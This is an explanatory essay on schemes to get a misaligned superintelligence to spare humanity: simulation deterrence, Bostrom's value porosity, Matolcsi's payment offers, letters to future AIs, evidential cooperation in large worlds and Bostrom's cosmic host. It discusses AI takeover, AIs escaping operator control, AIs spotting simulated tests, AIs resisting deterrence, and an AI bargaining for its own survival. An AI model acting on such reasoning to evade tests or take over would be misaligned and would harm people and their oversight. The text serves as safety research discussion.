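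Nelson worked out a formal version in *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007). Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. One of them would succeed and the other would build a version of AIXI by mistake, but nobody can tell which, so they toss a coin for the job. Suppose Alice is the competent one. She announces before the toss that if she wins, her friendly AI will build the same AIXI that Bob would have built and feed it the same observations, so AIXI sees the same things whoever wins.

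AIXI maximises only its reward signal. It gets 1 if it takes over the real world without regard for people, and 0.999 if it takes over but treats them well, leaving them reasonable freedom. In Alice's simulation, it gets 0.999 for treating people well and 0 otherwise. Treating people well guarantees 0.999, so AIXI does it whenever it assigns a probability above 0.001 to being in the simulation. Under the universal prior, this condition can hold even if the program describing the simulated AIXI is about 10 bits longer than the one describing the real AIXI.

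The friendly AI also has to be predictable. Nelson's AIXI assumes it will get no reward in any future it can't compute, so it would disregard the possibility that it was in a simulation run by an AI it didn't understand, and act as if its world were real.

Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but might still be worth trying, given the stakes. He listed several ways for an AI to be "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it ever considered simulations. It might reject the idea because it reasons badly, because it evolved to ignore the idea, or because its makers programmed it to assume that its world is real. If it follows evidential decision theory (EDT), it might create many simulated copies of itself and reward them for taking over, so that taking over becomes evidence that it is one of them. Its goals might also concern only things outside any simulation, or include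 a rule against letting anyone manipulate it.

In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted the similarity to Elga's story about Dr. Evil. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let the threat to his duplicate deter him, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion.

An AI with a policy of refusing threats might ignore Nelson's promise. In the comments on Armstrong's *The Evil AI Overlord List* (2012), a reader suggested warning AIs that their simulators might destroy them for attacking humanity. Yudkowsky called this blackmail and expected AIs with a good decision theory to ignore it. Another reader replied that it was a test and not a threat, because anyone building an AI would want to test it before releasing it.

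With Nelson's numbers, either description can be right, depending on how the AI counts its rewards. Without the simulation, AIXI exists only if Bob wins the toss, and then gets 1, so its average over both outcomes is 0.5 if not existing counts as 0. With the simulation, it exists either way and can get 0.999 each time. An AI that averages over both outcomes should welcome the simulation. But an AI that cares only about the average reward of whichever copies exist goes from 1 to 0.999. It would have been better off if Alice had never thought of the plan, so it has a reason to be the kind of AI that ignores it.

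### Goals that other superintelligences can satisfy cheaply

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) suggested a fallback, because programming an AI with human values was far beyond anyone's ability. Programmers would instead give the AI a simpler goal that made it follow the lead of superintelligences elsewhere, in the hope that some of them care about beings like us.

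In the original version, the AI would copy whatever alien superintelligences build. To make a reasonable copy, it would have to treat a large human as more like a small human than like a cylinder of the same size and mass, which is difficult to program. In another version, the AI would work out what instructions an alien superintelligence would give if asked. Programmers would have to define a superintelligent agent and specify how the AI should reason about a question that nobody actually asks.

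Bostrom's new idea was value porosity, in which the AI would want other superintelligences to make a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file. The AI can't make cookies in places beyond its reach, but a superintelligence there could make one with very few resources. The AI would therefore be willing to do a lot for superintelligences that it expects to make cookies in return. If some of them care about young civilisations, they could use this influence to have the AI look after people on Earth. They wouldn't need to know anything about those people, because the AI would.

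Leaving out a very small extra term, Bostrom's formula for what the AI values is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

where U₁ is everything else it wants, U₂ is the fraction of superintelligences that make the cookie, and γ is the weight on cookies. Suppose the attempt to program human values has failed so badly that U₁ is just the number of paperclips. The AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies, and γ is 0.1. Raising U₂ from zero to 1% multiplies U by 1.001, so the AI would give up about 10⁸ galaxies for it. If the alien AIs capture 1% of this, 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have 1% of the say within that group, people get 100 galaxies. (Bostrom gives 10⁹ and a thousand, which is ten times what his formula implies.) A hundred galaxies would be plenty for most human purposes.

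The cookie is hard to design. Other superintelligences have to be able to guess what it is, though they could make a septillion different files using few resources to be safe. Civilisations at our level must not make it by accident, because they have nothing to offer in return. The AI also needs a sensible way to count superintelligences. If it counted every one, an alien AI could gain influence by copying itself. Counting only those that arose independently would remove that incentive, but an alien AI could still gain by preventing others from arising.

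Free riding is another problem. If many young AIs want cookies, superintelligences may make every plausible kind anyway, and our AI would get its cookies without doing anything in return. Bostrom suggests counting only cookies made specifically to trade with this AI, which again requires a definition that nobody has. His plan also assumes that acausal trade generally leads to cooperation. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) wouldn't do anything in exchange for cookies at all.

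### Paying AIs that spare humanity

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) returned to the idea of simulations but relied mainly on rewards. Matolcsi imagines that humans in another branch of reality build a superintelligence that shares their values, and that these humans spread through much of their universe. They use a small part of their resources to simulate civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. When an AI takes over one of the simulated worlds, they watch what it does.

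To pass, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave humans alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that does this gets ten planets in the simulators' universe. If it harms people unnecessarily or starts investigating whether its world is real, it gets at most a server to run on.

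The AI has to rewrite its code before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. An AI in the real world will become more confident that its world is real as it colonises more space than anyone would bother to simulate, but by then it has already committed itself to leaving people alone.

If the AI gives up one planet for the chance of ten, p has to be above 1/11, or about 9%. But sparing people might cost it more than a planet. The fastest way to start colonising space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that every year of delay puts one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. If aliens are expanding towards us, he thinks that a year's delay could cost up to one part in 100 million. The formula gives the reward needed for different costs, all as shares of the AI's resources:

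| Cost of sparing people | Reward if p = 50% | Reward if p = 10% | Reward if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 9 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 million (a year's delay) | 1 in 100 million | 9 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (Nelson's example) | 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 | 999 in 1,000 |

Matolcsi believes that enough people care about their friends and families for humanity to set aside about one part in ten million for such payments. That would cover a year's delay if p is at least about 9%.

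The simulators can't improve the offer just by running more tests, at least for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Suppose a share s of civilisations like ours survive, and each spends a budget B on rewards, divided equally among n tests. A larger n makes the AI more likely to be in a test but shrinks each reward in proportion, so n drops out of the condition:

sB > (1 − s)c

Matolcsi accepts this point. He would still run many tests, because an AI that doesn't strictly maximise expected value may respond better to a high chance of a modest reward than to a tiny chance of a huge one.

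One commenter objected that a victorious AI could run simulations too, to reassure its younger self that humans probably weren't testing it. But simulations without rewards don't affect the younger AI's decision, because an AI inside one has nothing real to gain from killing people. The victorious AI would have to reward its copies for disobeying, and Matolcsi doubts that it would offer more than humans who are willing to give up many planets to save one.

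An AI with limited goals might accept much more demanding terms. If it wants only to survive, it gains much more from a guarantee of survival than from extra planets. Matolcsi would guarantee survival to any such AI that handed power to a successor aligned with humanity, give a 50% chance of survival to one that merely spared people, and give at most a 25% chance to one that harmed them unnecessarily.

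Even if the AI accepts the offer, many people could die during the takeover. An AI rushing to defeat its rivals might use weapons of mass destruction, because losing part of a ten-planet reward matters much less to it than losing the chance to take over. Matolcsi also thinks the AI might want things that no decent simulator would give it.

### Can the survivors afford it?

Nate Soares had already argued that decision theory would not save humanity in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Matolcsi says Soares mostly criticises weaker plans there, such as fooling an AI with present-day simulations or demanding half the universe in exchange for less than half. In the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal, Soares turned to whether the surviving humans would have enough resources to carry it out.

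He argues that someone can give humanity a 20% chance of aligning AI without thinking that it succeeds in 20% of branches. The doubt may be about a fact that is the same in every branch, such as how difficult alignment is. Nearly all the branches that resemble ours might then fail. If success needed 75 quantum coin tosses to come out right, only one branch in about 4 × 10²² would succeed. The survivors would struggle to buy the others even a single star if they spent everything they had.

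Matolcsi found this much too pessimistic. He argued that history is chaotic enough for many accidents to change the outcome, such as a nuclear attack on Taiwan that halted chip development. The survivors could also come from a branch that split from ours 200 years ago, as long as they are similar enough to think of the same plan. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago, because they could change who was born, but he guessed that they would not be enough starting now. However, survivors from branches that split off earlier would have far more failed civilisations to rescue and less reason to favour ours.

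The survivors would also have to work out what to offer. Some AIs might want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, and Soares doubted that the survivors could tell which kind had killed their relatives. Matolcsi replied that the simulated AI doesn't have to match the real one. Suppose God tells a paperclip maximiser and a corkscrew maximiser that one of them is in a simulation, and that the simulated one can earn ten planets by giving up one. Neither knows whether it is the simulated one, so both give up a planet.

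Soares answered that real AIs can't assume such even odds. Simulators who don't know which AIs really exist would have to spread their tests over a vast range of possible ones, so any particular AI would be very unlikely to appear among them. Matolcsi countered that a young AI knows no more than the simulators about which worlds are real, so what it sees would be equally surprising in a simulation and in reality, and would give it no reason to favour either. They did not resolve this, and the answer depends partly on the unsettled question of how an observer should reason about its own place in the world.

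Soares also expected competing offers. An AI in another doomed branch might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if our AI turned its last planet into staples. If that other AI has more resources than the surviving humans, its offer could win.

The AI might also recognise a test. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, argues that AI companies could not fake the real world. For example, an AI could make an extremely clever stock trade and watch a billion human trades respond over the next day. This objection is good against tests by companies but weaker against Matolcsi's simulators, who have superintelligent help and could alter the AI's thoughts. If necessary, they could stage the whole test on a real planet.

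The supplement's other objection applies to any simulator. An AI that imagines mysterious beings outside its universe has no particular reason to think they want it to be kind to humans. They might even be upset if it didn't kill humans. Matolcsi thinks the most obvious simulators are the descendants of a civilisation like ours, because they would have the best reason to simulate Earth when it builds advanced AI. He accepts that his plan could fail if there are many other equally likely simulators.

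By the end, Soares granted that somebody might pay an AI to spare humanity, but he thought the payer would more likely be a coalition of kind aliens, or nearby aliens buying copies of people's brain states from the AI. The remaining dispute is mostly about the size of s and B. If sparing people takes one part in 100 million of the AI's resources and survivors offer one part in ten million of theirs, about one civilisation in eleven has to survive for the offers to be enough. If survivors offer one part in a thousand, one in 100,000 is enough. Nobody has a good estimate of s or B.

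### Messages to future AIs

Nelson's promise and Matolcsi's offer can influence an AI only if it expects somebody to make them, so some people have written to future AIs directly. Turchin's message contains around 40 arguments for sparing humanity. Some are about simulators, while others are more practical, such as that killing everyone is irreversible and the AI might later regret it. Turchin calculated that the atoms in human bodies would be worth less than a hundred-billionth of an AI's resources, and estimated that publishing the message raised humanity's chance of survival by about 1%.

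Chakrabarti (2025) revised a similar 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller, hoping it would end up in training data. The letter suggests that the AI may be in a test, and that humans in other branches may do what the AI wants if it keeps people alive. If an AI thinks it shares human values but still wants to exterminate humanity, the letter asks it to check whether a plus sign in its calculations has become a minus sign.

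Matolcsi wrote his essay partly for AIs to read. An AI that finds it learns that some humans sincerely want to carry out the plan, which is evidence that people in luckier branches want to as well. But it is easy to want this before having to give anything up. Commenters pointed out that Matolcsi can't bind his future self, any more than a child can bind his adult self to spend a fortune on comic books. Matolcsi shares the worry. Once he and his friends are safe, he might decide, as a total utilitarian (who wants as much happiness as possible overall) would, that ten planets full of happy people are worth more than one Earth in another branch. He asks only that a few survivors keep their word, and a young AI can't rule out that some will.

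### Friendly and hostile simulators

An AI that spares people because a simulator might reward it could also harm them because a different simulator might reward it for that. Some of Matolcsi's commenters worried that such an AI would lose everything it owned to "outer gods". He replied that the AI might well think of friendly simulators first, in which case it would commit itself to sparing humanity before making any foolish deals. This commitment would protect people on Earth only if it held against every later offer.

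Bostrom's formula limits how much the AI will give up. With γ at 0.1, even a cookie from every superintelligence adds only a tenth to U, so the AI would never trade away more than about 9% of its galaxies. But a limit on resources does little to protect people. Sparing humanity or killing everyone takes few of a powerful AI's resources, so a hostile simulator could demand the killing and stay well within the limit.

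Nelson lists some of the safeguards against hostile simulators among the things that would defeat his plan. An AI programmed to assume that its world is real can't serve an imagined alien, but it also has no reason to fear a friendly AI's test. A rule against letting anyone manipulate the AI would have the same drawback if the rule covered rewards as well as threats.

Banning a task AI from modelling distant civilisations and superintelligences makes more sense if its operators can still correct it. They don't need a simulator's offers to keep it from killing people, and the ban protects it from hostile simulators. The offers matter if the AI has escaped the operators' control and still wants things that conflict with human survival. If the AI still follows the ban after escaping, it has one less possible reason to spare anyone.

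## Evidential cooperation in large worlds

An AI might have a reason to help distant minds even if none of them is simulating it, rewarding it or thinking about it. Oesterheld (2017) argued in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that when you promote the values of agents elsewhere, you get evidence that some of them are promoting yours. Most writers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

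The argument builds on a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply C or D without consulting one another. Replying C gives each of the other nineteen $2, while replying D gives the player $5. The players care only about their own money, and the letter says that Hofstadter chose them because they think alike about such puzzles. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by replying D. But each player gets $38 if everyone replies C and only $5 if everyone replies D. A player who thinks like the others can take their own C as evidence that most of the others are also choosing C, and C then has the higher expected payoff.

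This rarely matters on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about what other people will do than our own choices. Oesterheld therefore considers the game in a universe so large that it contains vast numbers of agents who reason about such choices the way we do, but whom we will never observe. Their goals differ from ours, and some of them care about what happens in places they can't reach, including here. Each of them can sometimes do a lot for the goals of others while setting its own back only a little. If we help, that is evidence that they help too, and some of them can further our goals.

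For example, an agent that cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world with hardly any suffering. It could remove a little more, which is worth 1 to it, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. An agent elsewhere that cares about art might live in a world with plenty of art but also a lot of suffering that would be easy to relieve. If the two agents reason alike, both do better by helping each other.

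Agents don't have to repay favours directly. Nguyen and Aldred's *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* describes three agents in a cycle, where each can benefit only the next, but all gain if all three help. An agent can't make an exception for itself, however. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. The other players have no reason to favour Dennis, but each has the same reason to favour themselves as he does, so his exception is evidence that everybody makes one.

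### When helping pays

Let n be the number of distant agents whose choices are linked to the AI's in this way. Let r be the rise in the chance that each of them helps, given that the AI helps. If each helper is worth b to the AI's values and helping costs the AI c, then helping is the better choice when

nrb > c

Suppose there is one other agent, and each can give up 1 unit of value to give the other 3. The AI should then help only if r is above one third. For example, if the other agent helps with probability 60% when the AI helps and 20% when it doesn't, the AI expects 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 from helping and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from not helping, so it should help. If the 60% were only 50%, the AI would expect 0.5 from helping and should refuse. In Hofstadter's game, which has nineteen other players, the threshold falls to 5/38, or about 13%.

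The condition seems very easy to meet when there are many agents. Oesterheld supposes that our choice to cooperate has no bearing on 99.99% of agents, but raises the chance that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point. We can then expect ten million more of them to cooperate. As long as the links between our choice and theirs are mostly independent, many more agents will almost certainly help, so the argument doesn't depend on a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

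However, large numbers also increase what the AI's values lose when it cooperates. If the AI spends its resources on other values, agents who share its own values probably do the same, because they resemble it. Nguyen and Aldred include this in a model with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share the AI's values. Each agent can either take $1 for its own values or have $3 divided equally among all million. When the AI chooses an option, the probability that another agent chooses it rises by 0.002 if that agent shares the AI's values and by 0.001 otherwise. If the AI takes the dollar, its values gain about $21, nearly all of it from like-minded agents who also take theirs. If it has the $3 divided, its values gain about $30, nearly all of it from agents with different values.

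Halving both influences leaves sharing ahead, by about $15 to $11. Changing the ratio between them can reverse the result:

| Influence on agents with other values, as a share of influence on like-minded agents | Gain from sharing | Gain from taking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $60 | $21 |
| 50% | $30 | $21 |
| 25% | $15 | $21 |
| 10% | $7 | $21 |

The break-even point is again about one third, because sharing produces three times what the sharer gives up. But in a large world the threshold applies to this ratio, not to r itself. An AI could therefore have good reason to help even if its link to every distant agent is very weak. It could also have a strong link to some agents and no reason to help, if those agents already share its values.

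In his example calculation, Oesterheld assumes that every agent's choice is perfectly correlated with every other's, whatever their values. Under this assumption, the AI should promote another agent's values whenever it can do more for them than for its own, however small the difference.

### What an AI would have to model

To act on this, an AI would need some idea of what distant agents value, what resources they have and how they make decisions. It can ignore many of their values, because nothing it does on Earth can help an alien that cares only about its own planet. Oesterheld suggests inferring the rest from how evolution and culture tend to shape values. Nguyen and Aldred expect agents who practise ECL to care more about happiness and suffering than about, say, the traditional family, and to prefer more resources to fewer. The values of misaligned AIs elsewhere are harder to guess,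 because such an AI could want almost anything.

Agents gain most from helping each other when their own goals have diminishing returns. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example with two people, Alice and Bob, placed here in separate universes. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice gains 1 for every unit spent on her goals in either universe. Bob gains √(2x) from x units spent on his goals in one universe, so the first units spent in each universe help him most. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2. If each instead spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets 2 + 2 = 4. Both are better off, even though Bob spends 3 of his 5 units on Alice's goals.

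Both would also be better off if each spent 1.5 or 2.4 units on Bob's goals, and they can't discuss which amount to choose. Treutlein proves that the agents can reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Oesterheld had already recommended maximising such a sum, but the weights are hard to choose. Multiplying someone's utility by 100 doesn't change their preferences, but it makes them count for 100 times as much in the sum. One remedy is to rescale all the utilities so that they vary equally, but Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

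Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of each side's gains over having no deal. Alice and Bob would then each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.8. A few plausible axioms lead to this solution, so similar agents might settle on it without communicating.

In the full model, the agents are unsure what values and resources the others have. Suppose that, among the agents who decide the same way as the AI, a fraction q have different values from it. If each of these would add 3 to the AI's goals by helping, and each agent that shares the AI's values would take away 1, the AI gains when 3q > 1 − q, or when q is above one quarter. Treutlein argues that q can also include doubts about whether other agents reason in the same way. In one version, where goals have square-root returns like Bob's, the gains from trade are roughly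 proportional to the square of each side's belief in the other, so halving that belief leaves about a quarter of the gains. The gains shrink more slowly if returns diminish faster.

An AI could also know too much about its partners to cooperate with them. In another version of Hofstadter's game, a postal worker whose predictions are almost always right tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will reply D. The player's own choice then provides almost no further evidence about theirs, so the player replies D. Everyone who hears such a prediction does the same, and they all end up poorer. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an AI that modelled distant minds closely enough to know their choices would lose its reason to help them. An updateless AI would avoid this by following the policy it would have chosen before it learned their choices.

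So ECL needs rough statistics about distant agents more than detailed models of any of them. In the discussion of *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a list of objections and replies, one participant suggested that learning a lot about a partner helps with acausal trade but harms ECL. Rough statistics are also safer, because an AI that knows only the general distribution of alien values contains no simulated alien that could suffer or try to take control.

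### How its conduct would change

An AI that accepted ECL would pursue a compromise between its own goals and those of the agents it hoped to influence. Lukas Finnveden explains how this reduces conflict in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023). Suppose two factions, A and B, are competing for influence over the future. A supporter of A can spend money on the contest or on something both factions want, such as preventing human extinction. A supporter of B on a distant planet faces the equivalent choice. If the supporter of A chooses the common cause, A loses a little influence here. But that choice is evidence that B's distant supporters are also choosing the common cause, which gives A more influence there. An AI reasoning this way would put less effort into winning such contests. It would also help rival values when doing so barely set back its own, and avoid actions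 that benefited it slightly but harmed those values badly.

Finnveden tentatively estimates that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his own. He concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about those people's values as about his own. If the figure is exactly 10%, he should help them only when he can do more than ten times as much for their values as for his. Sharing produces only three times as much in Nguyen and Aldred's model, so at that figure he should take the dollar.

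For AI that shares human values, Finnveden is inclined to leave most of these questions to the future, when people will know more about what others value and will be deciding what to do with the resources of space. He worries that someone will make an irreversible mistake before then, such as a rash commitment. People who follow EDT could also learn too much too early, since they can influence only what they don't yet know.

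A misaligned AI that accepted ECL might treat people better. Finnveden suggests that it might leave humanity a utopia the size of the solar system instead of killing everyone. As with the simulators' offers, this depends on distant agents caring about us, and they would have to value the survival of young civilisations more than anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources. The AI might also trade with alien civilisations and avoid fighting them. Finnveden estimates that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to work on getting misaligned AIs to treat aliens well, but he doesn't estimate how valuable that work would be without ECL.

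Finnveden thinks ECL provides only a minor reason to find an AI takeover more acceptable, which is that distant AIs with similar goals would welcome it. Finnveden would be surprised if this halved the value of preventing misalignment. Human decisions are weaker evidence of what AIs will do than of what evolved aliens will do, because AIs have less similar minds and face less similar choices. The AI that takes over also might not accept ECL. Designers could try to ensure that a misaligned AI at least pursues goals that distant AIs would approve of, but Finnveden finds it very hard to tell which changes would do more good than harm.

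### Do agents with different values decide alike?

The ratio in the table is the weakest point in the argument. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim Buhler argues that agents whose decisions are closely linked probably have a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or design, which also tends to give them similar values. Similarly, two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related, and evolution only occasionally produces the same result twice. Buhler wrote this in 2023 and published it later with a warning that he no longer agreed with all of it.

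Buhler also thinks the link between agents' decisions is easily broken. Two agents with the same decision theory may still weigh the evidence for ECL differently, and a person's mood might be enough to change their conclusion. He asks whether Alice's decision after lunch is more likely to match the one she would have made before lunch or that of a random alien who accepts ECL. If the earlier Alice is the more likely match, the agents most closely linked to us mostly share our values and have little to trade with us.

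In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) likewise sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly linked much more closely to those who share their values than to those who don't. He doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide advanced superintelligences either.

Defenders of ECL reply that an agent can use EDT whatever its goals, and that the argument for helping is much the same whether the agent wants to reduce suffering or create art. Its values therefore shouldn't greatly affect whether it finds the argument persuasive. Nguyen and Aldred add that successful agents probably come to reason in similar ways. These points make it plausible that agents with different values sometimes reach the same conclusion, but they don't establish that such agents do so at least a third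 as reliably as agents with the same values. Nguyen believes the ratio is high enough for ECL to matter, but Nguyen and Aldred take no joint position and call the size of the ratio highly contested. The doubt is particularly serious for an AI because the agents most like it are copies of itself, which normally want the same things.

A distant agent might tend to do the opposite of what the AI does. Oesterheld expects such agents to be rare, because evolution would have little reason to produce them. Pairs of agents that act oppositely also can't make up most of the pairs in a large group, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

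### Which decision theories support ECL?

ECL gives an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) no reason to help distant agents, since it can't affect them. Oesterheld holds that the argument works under most alternatives to CDT, including EDT and updateless theories. *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026) argues that one of these alternatives, a logical decision theory called functional decision theory, is ill-defined. Its defenders admit that they can't say exactly what would follow if a fixed program had a different output, and jessicata thinks the question has no proper answer. EDT can be applied without answering that question.

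An AI that is unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct may still have a reason to act on ECL. Treutlein notes that even a small degree of belief in EDT might be enough, because far more is at stake if EDT is right and the AI's choice is evidence about a huge number of worlds. This wager requires a common scale for comparing the stakes under the two theories. It also gives the most weight to whichever theory implies the most influence, and an AI that reasons this way might be easy to mislead with other claims about enormous stakes.

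### Mistaken help and unequal partners

Even if the links are strong enough, an AI may not know what would help its partners. Buhler thinks that finding out what they want would take extremely accurate simulations, and that the effort would far outweigh the likely gains. He expects anyone who acts on cruder guesses to be exploited more often than rewarded. Nguyen and Aldred point out that an AI also can't rely on helping badly while others help well, because partners who expect useless help have no reason to take part. Buhler's objection is more convincing against elaborate favours than against restraint, because an AI doesn't need to know much about aliens to guess that most of them would rather not see resources destroyed in a war.

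The most useful partners may be the hardest to influence. A misaligned superintelligence could do a lot for human values, but its decisions are probably only weakly correlated with ours. Near-copies of us in other branches of reality are much easier to influence, but they have less power and would do many of the things we want anyway. Agents with very rare goals may have no reason to cooperate, because only a tiny share of other agents' help would go to them.

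Unequal positions also make it harder to say what a fair compromise is. The Nash bargaining solution depends on what each agent would get without a deal, but nobody in ECL makes or rejects offers, so the no-deal outcome has to be assumed. One could assume that everyone would pursue their own goals, or that they would do whatever most improved their bargaining position, including harming others. Treutlein shows that the second assumption can produce a compromise that leaves some agents worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals, which would be close to extortion even though nobody makes threats.

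A group of agents might also do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only among themselves. Treutlein shows that if everyone outside such a group goes back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no compromise that every group prefers to keep.

In Treutlein's model, any outcome that everyone prefers to uncoordinated self-interest can be an equilibrium, meaning that each agent's choice is the best one given what it implies about the others' choices. Many forms of cooperation can therefore be rational under EDT, including compromises that heavily favour one side, and the result leaves open which one agents should choose. The model also assumes a finite number of agents, although an infinite universe is the kind most likely to be large enough for ECL.

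### Reasoning this way now or later

An AI could be better off without ECL today even if it should eventually adopt it. The case for using it now is weak. Nobody knows whether the ratio of influences is high enough, and a task AI with limited jobs has few resources of its own to offer. An AI that changed its goals to suit agents it had only imagined would also be vulnerable to manipulative ones. Treutlein warns that promoting ECL could make other risks from advanced AI worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of this research took place, no longer prioritises ECL, according to its *Overview*.

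Finnveden suggests that it might be good to keep early AIs from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent. Under EDT, an AI would have less influence over distant agents if it learned what they choose during the wait. But an AI that doesn't think about these topics is unlikely to learn this, so a temporary ban would help to preserve whatever influence it has.

It takes much less evidence to justify leaving an AI able to use ECL later. An AI that reasons well can examine ECL and reject it if it is mistaken, but if ECL is right, a Sovereign that could never consider it might miss gains from trade across all the space it controls. Oesterheld thinks that ensuring future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory is perhaps the most important practical consequence of the argument.

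Designers could rule out ECL without meaning to. They might build a Sovereign that can never abandon CDT, has goals that ignore everything beyond its reach, or is permanently banned from thinking about aliens. A similar ban does less damage in a task AI, as long as its operators can lift it or leave it out of the next system they build.

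## Bostrom's proposal that AI should respect the norms of older civilisations

In evidential cooperation (ECL), an AI compromises with distant agents because its choice is evidence about theirs. Bostrom proposes a broader kind of deference in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He thinks older and more powerful civilisations may share something like a code of conduct, and that any superintelligence we build should respect it. In his view, insisting that human values must always prevail could be like ignoring the rules of a society you have just joined. The paper is a draft in outline form, and Bostrom hedges most of its claims.

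### From a host to its norms

Bostrom starts from the claim that a cosmic host probably exists. The host may not control everything, because some regions could lie beyond the physical reach of all its members. Even a simulator that can reach every part of our world may choose not to intervene. Bostrom compares such a simulator to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees this, but might not do so out of respect for the child's autonomy, even though they still hope for that result.

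Members of the host may care about what happens in regions they don't control. One member might want people on Earth to live well. Member A might want us to act in a certain way because member B is modelling us and will do more of what A wants if we act that way. Members can also acausally influence places they will never reach.

None of this requires the host to agree on anything, and Bostrom allows that its members might be in conflict. But he suggests several ways they could come to share norms. Advanced societies that have AI advisers and can redesign themselves might converge on similar values. Even failed attempts to align AI could conceivably go wrong in the same direction on every planet. Members that still disagreed could settle on common rules through contact or by predicting one another, much as two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

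If such norms exist, we have a prudential reason to respect them, because the host's response could affect things we care about. For minds beyond our causal reach, this reason normally applies only under evidential decision theory (EDT) or an updateless theory. Bostrom also gives moral reasons. Morality may partly consist of these norms. If morality is independent of what anyone thinks, the host is more likely than we are to have discovered it, since it knows more about nearly everything else. Ordinary duties of consideration might also extend to the host. A passenger in a shared sleeping compartment may have a moral reason to leave the window open if all the others have asked, even if the passenger is strong enough to shut it. The analogy is weaker for the host, which has made no request that we know of and may never be affected by what we do.

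### Why the AI has to work out the norms

Bostrom wants superintelligence to become a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates widely and respects the host's preferences. It could use some resources for its own purposes and have some say over the norms, but it could not decide for itself how much of either it gets. Bostrom imagines schemes that give a vote to each civilisation, a vote to each joule of free energy, or more votes to older civilisations. A newcomer shouldn't pick the scheme that looks fairest to it and insist on it.

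An AI can only respect these norms if it knows roughly what they are, and humans can't tell it. As long as the host doesn't communicate with us, we may have to rely on our own moral thinking, perhaps helped by imagining what observers with a different evolutionary history would conclude. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out the norms, understanding the reasons for them and acting on them. His proposal therefore requires some AI to think about distant civilisations, so it couldn't work under a permanent version of Yudkowsky's rule.

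A temporary ban on early AI would be easier to reconcile with the proposal. Bostrom considers keeping resources in reserve until our descendants hear from the host or come close to being its equals. But he points out that our descendants might not want to follow the host's norms. They might also have less reason to, because some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty. People who don't yet know whether they will be rich or poor have a selfish reason to choose fair rules, but they lose it once they find out. ECL has the same weakness under EDT.

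### Timing and easily satisfied goals

Bostrom argues that the host may want us to build superintelligence because the host's wishes currently have little effect on what happens here. Humans mostly don't know or care what it wants, and have almost no power beyond one planet. A superintelligence could change that. But the host would have this reason to want one only if it expected our region to go better with a superintelligence than without, and it might not welcome a quarrelsome one.

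Bostrom tentatively concludes that the host would, other things equal, disfavour delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds superintelligence. The host probably cares little about the lost time itself. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops voluntarily to check its safety mechanisms, and the pause ends naturally as competitors catch up. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to stop everyone from running advanced AI models. The second pause is more likely to become permanent, because public hostility could harden and the agencies enforcing the ban could gain power.

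A delay might also change what kind of superintelligence we build, which could reverse Bostrom's conclusion about speed. He says he can't tell whether the change would please the host. Suppose the host cares only about getting a friendly superintelligence. If we hurry, there is a 95% chance that we build superintelligence and, if we do, a 50% chance that it is friendly, which gives 47.5% overall. If a pause lowers the chance of building it to 90% but raises the chance that it is friendly to 60%, the overall chance rises to 54%, and the host should want the pause. Bostrom acknowledges that the host may prefer us to solve alignment first if waiting doesn't significantly raise the risk of never building superintelligence.

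Bostrom returned to the question of timing in a 2026 working paper, which an online magazine describes as a case for "cautious acceleration" (Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026)). The paper concerns the interests of people alive today, and its argument doesn't rely on the host.

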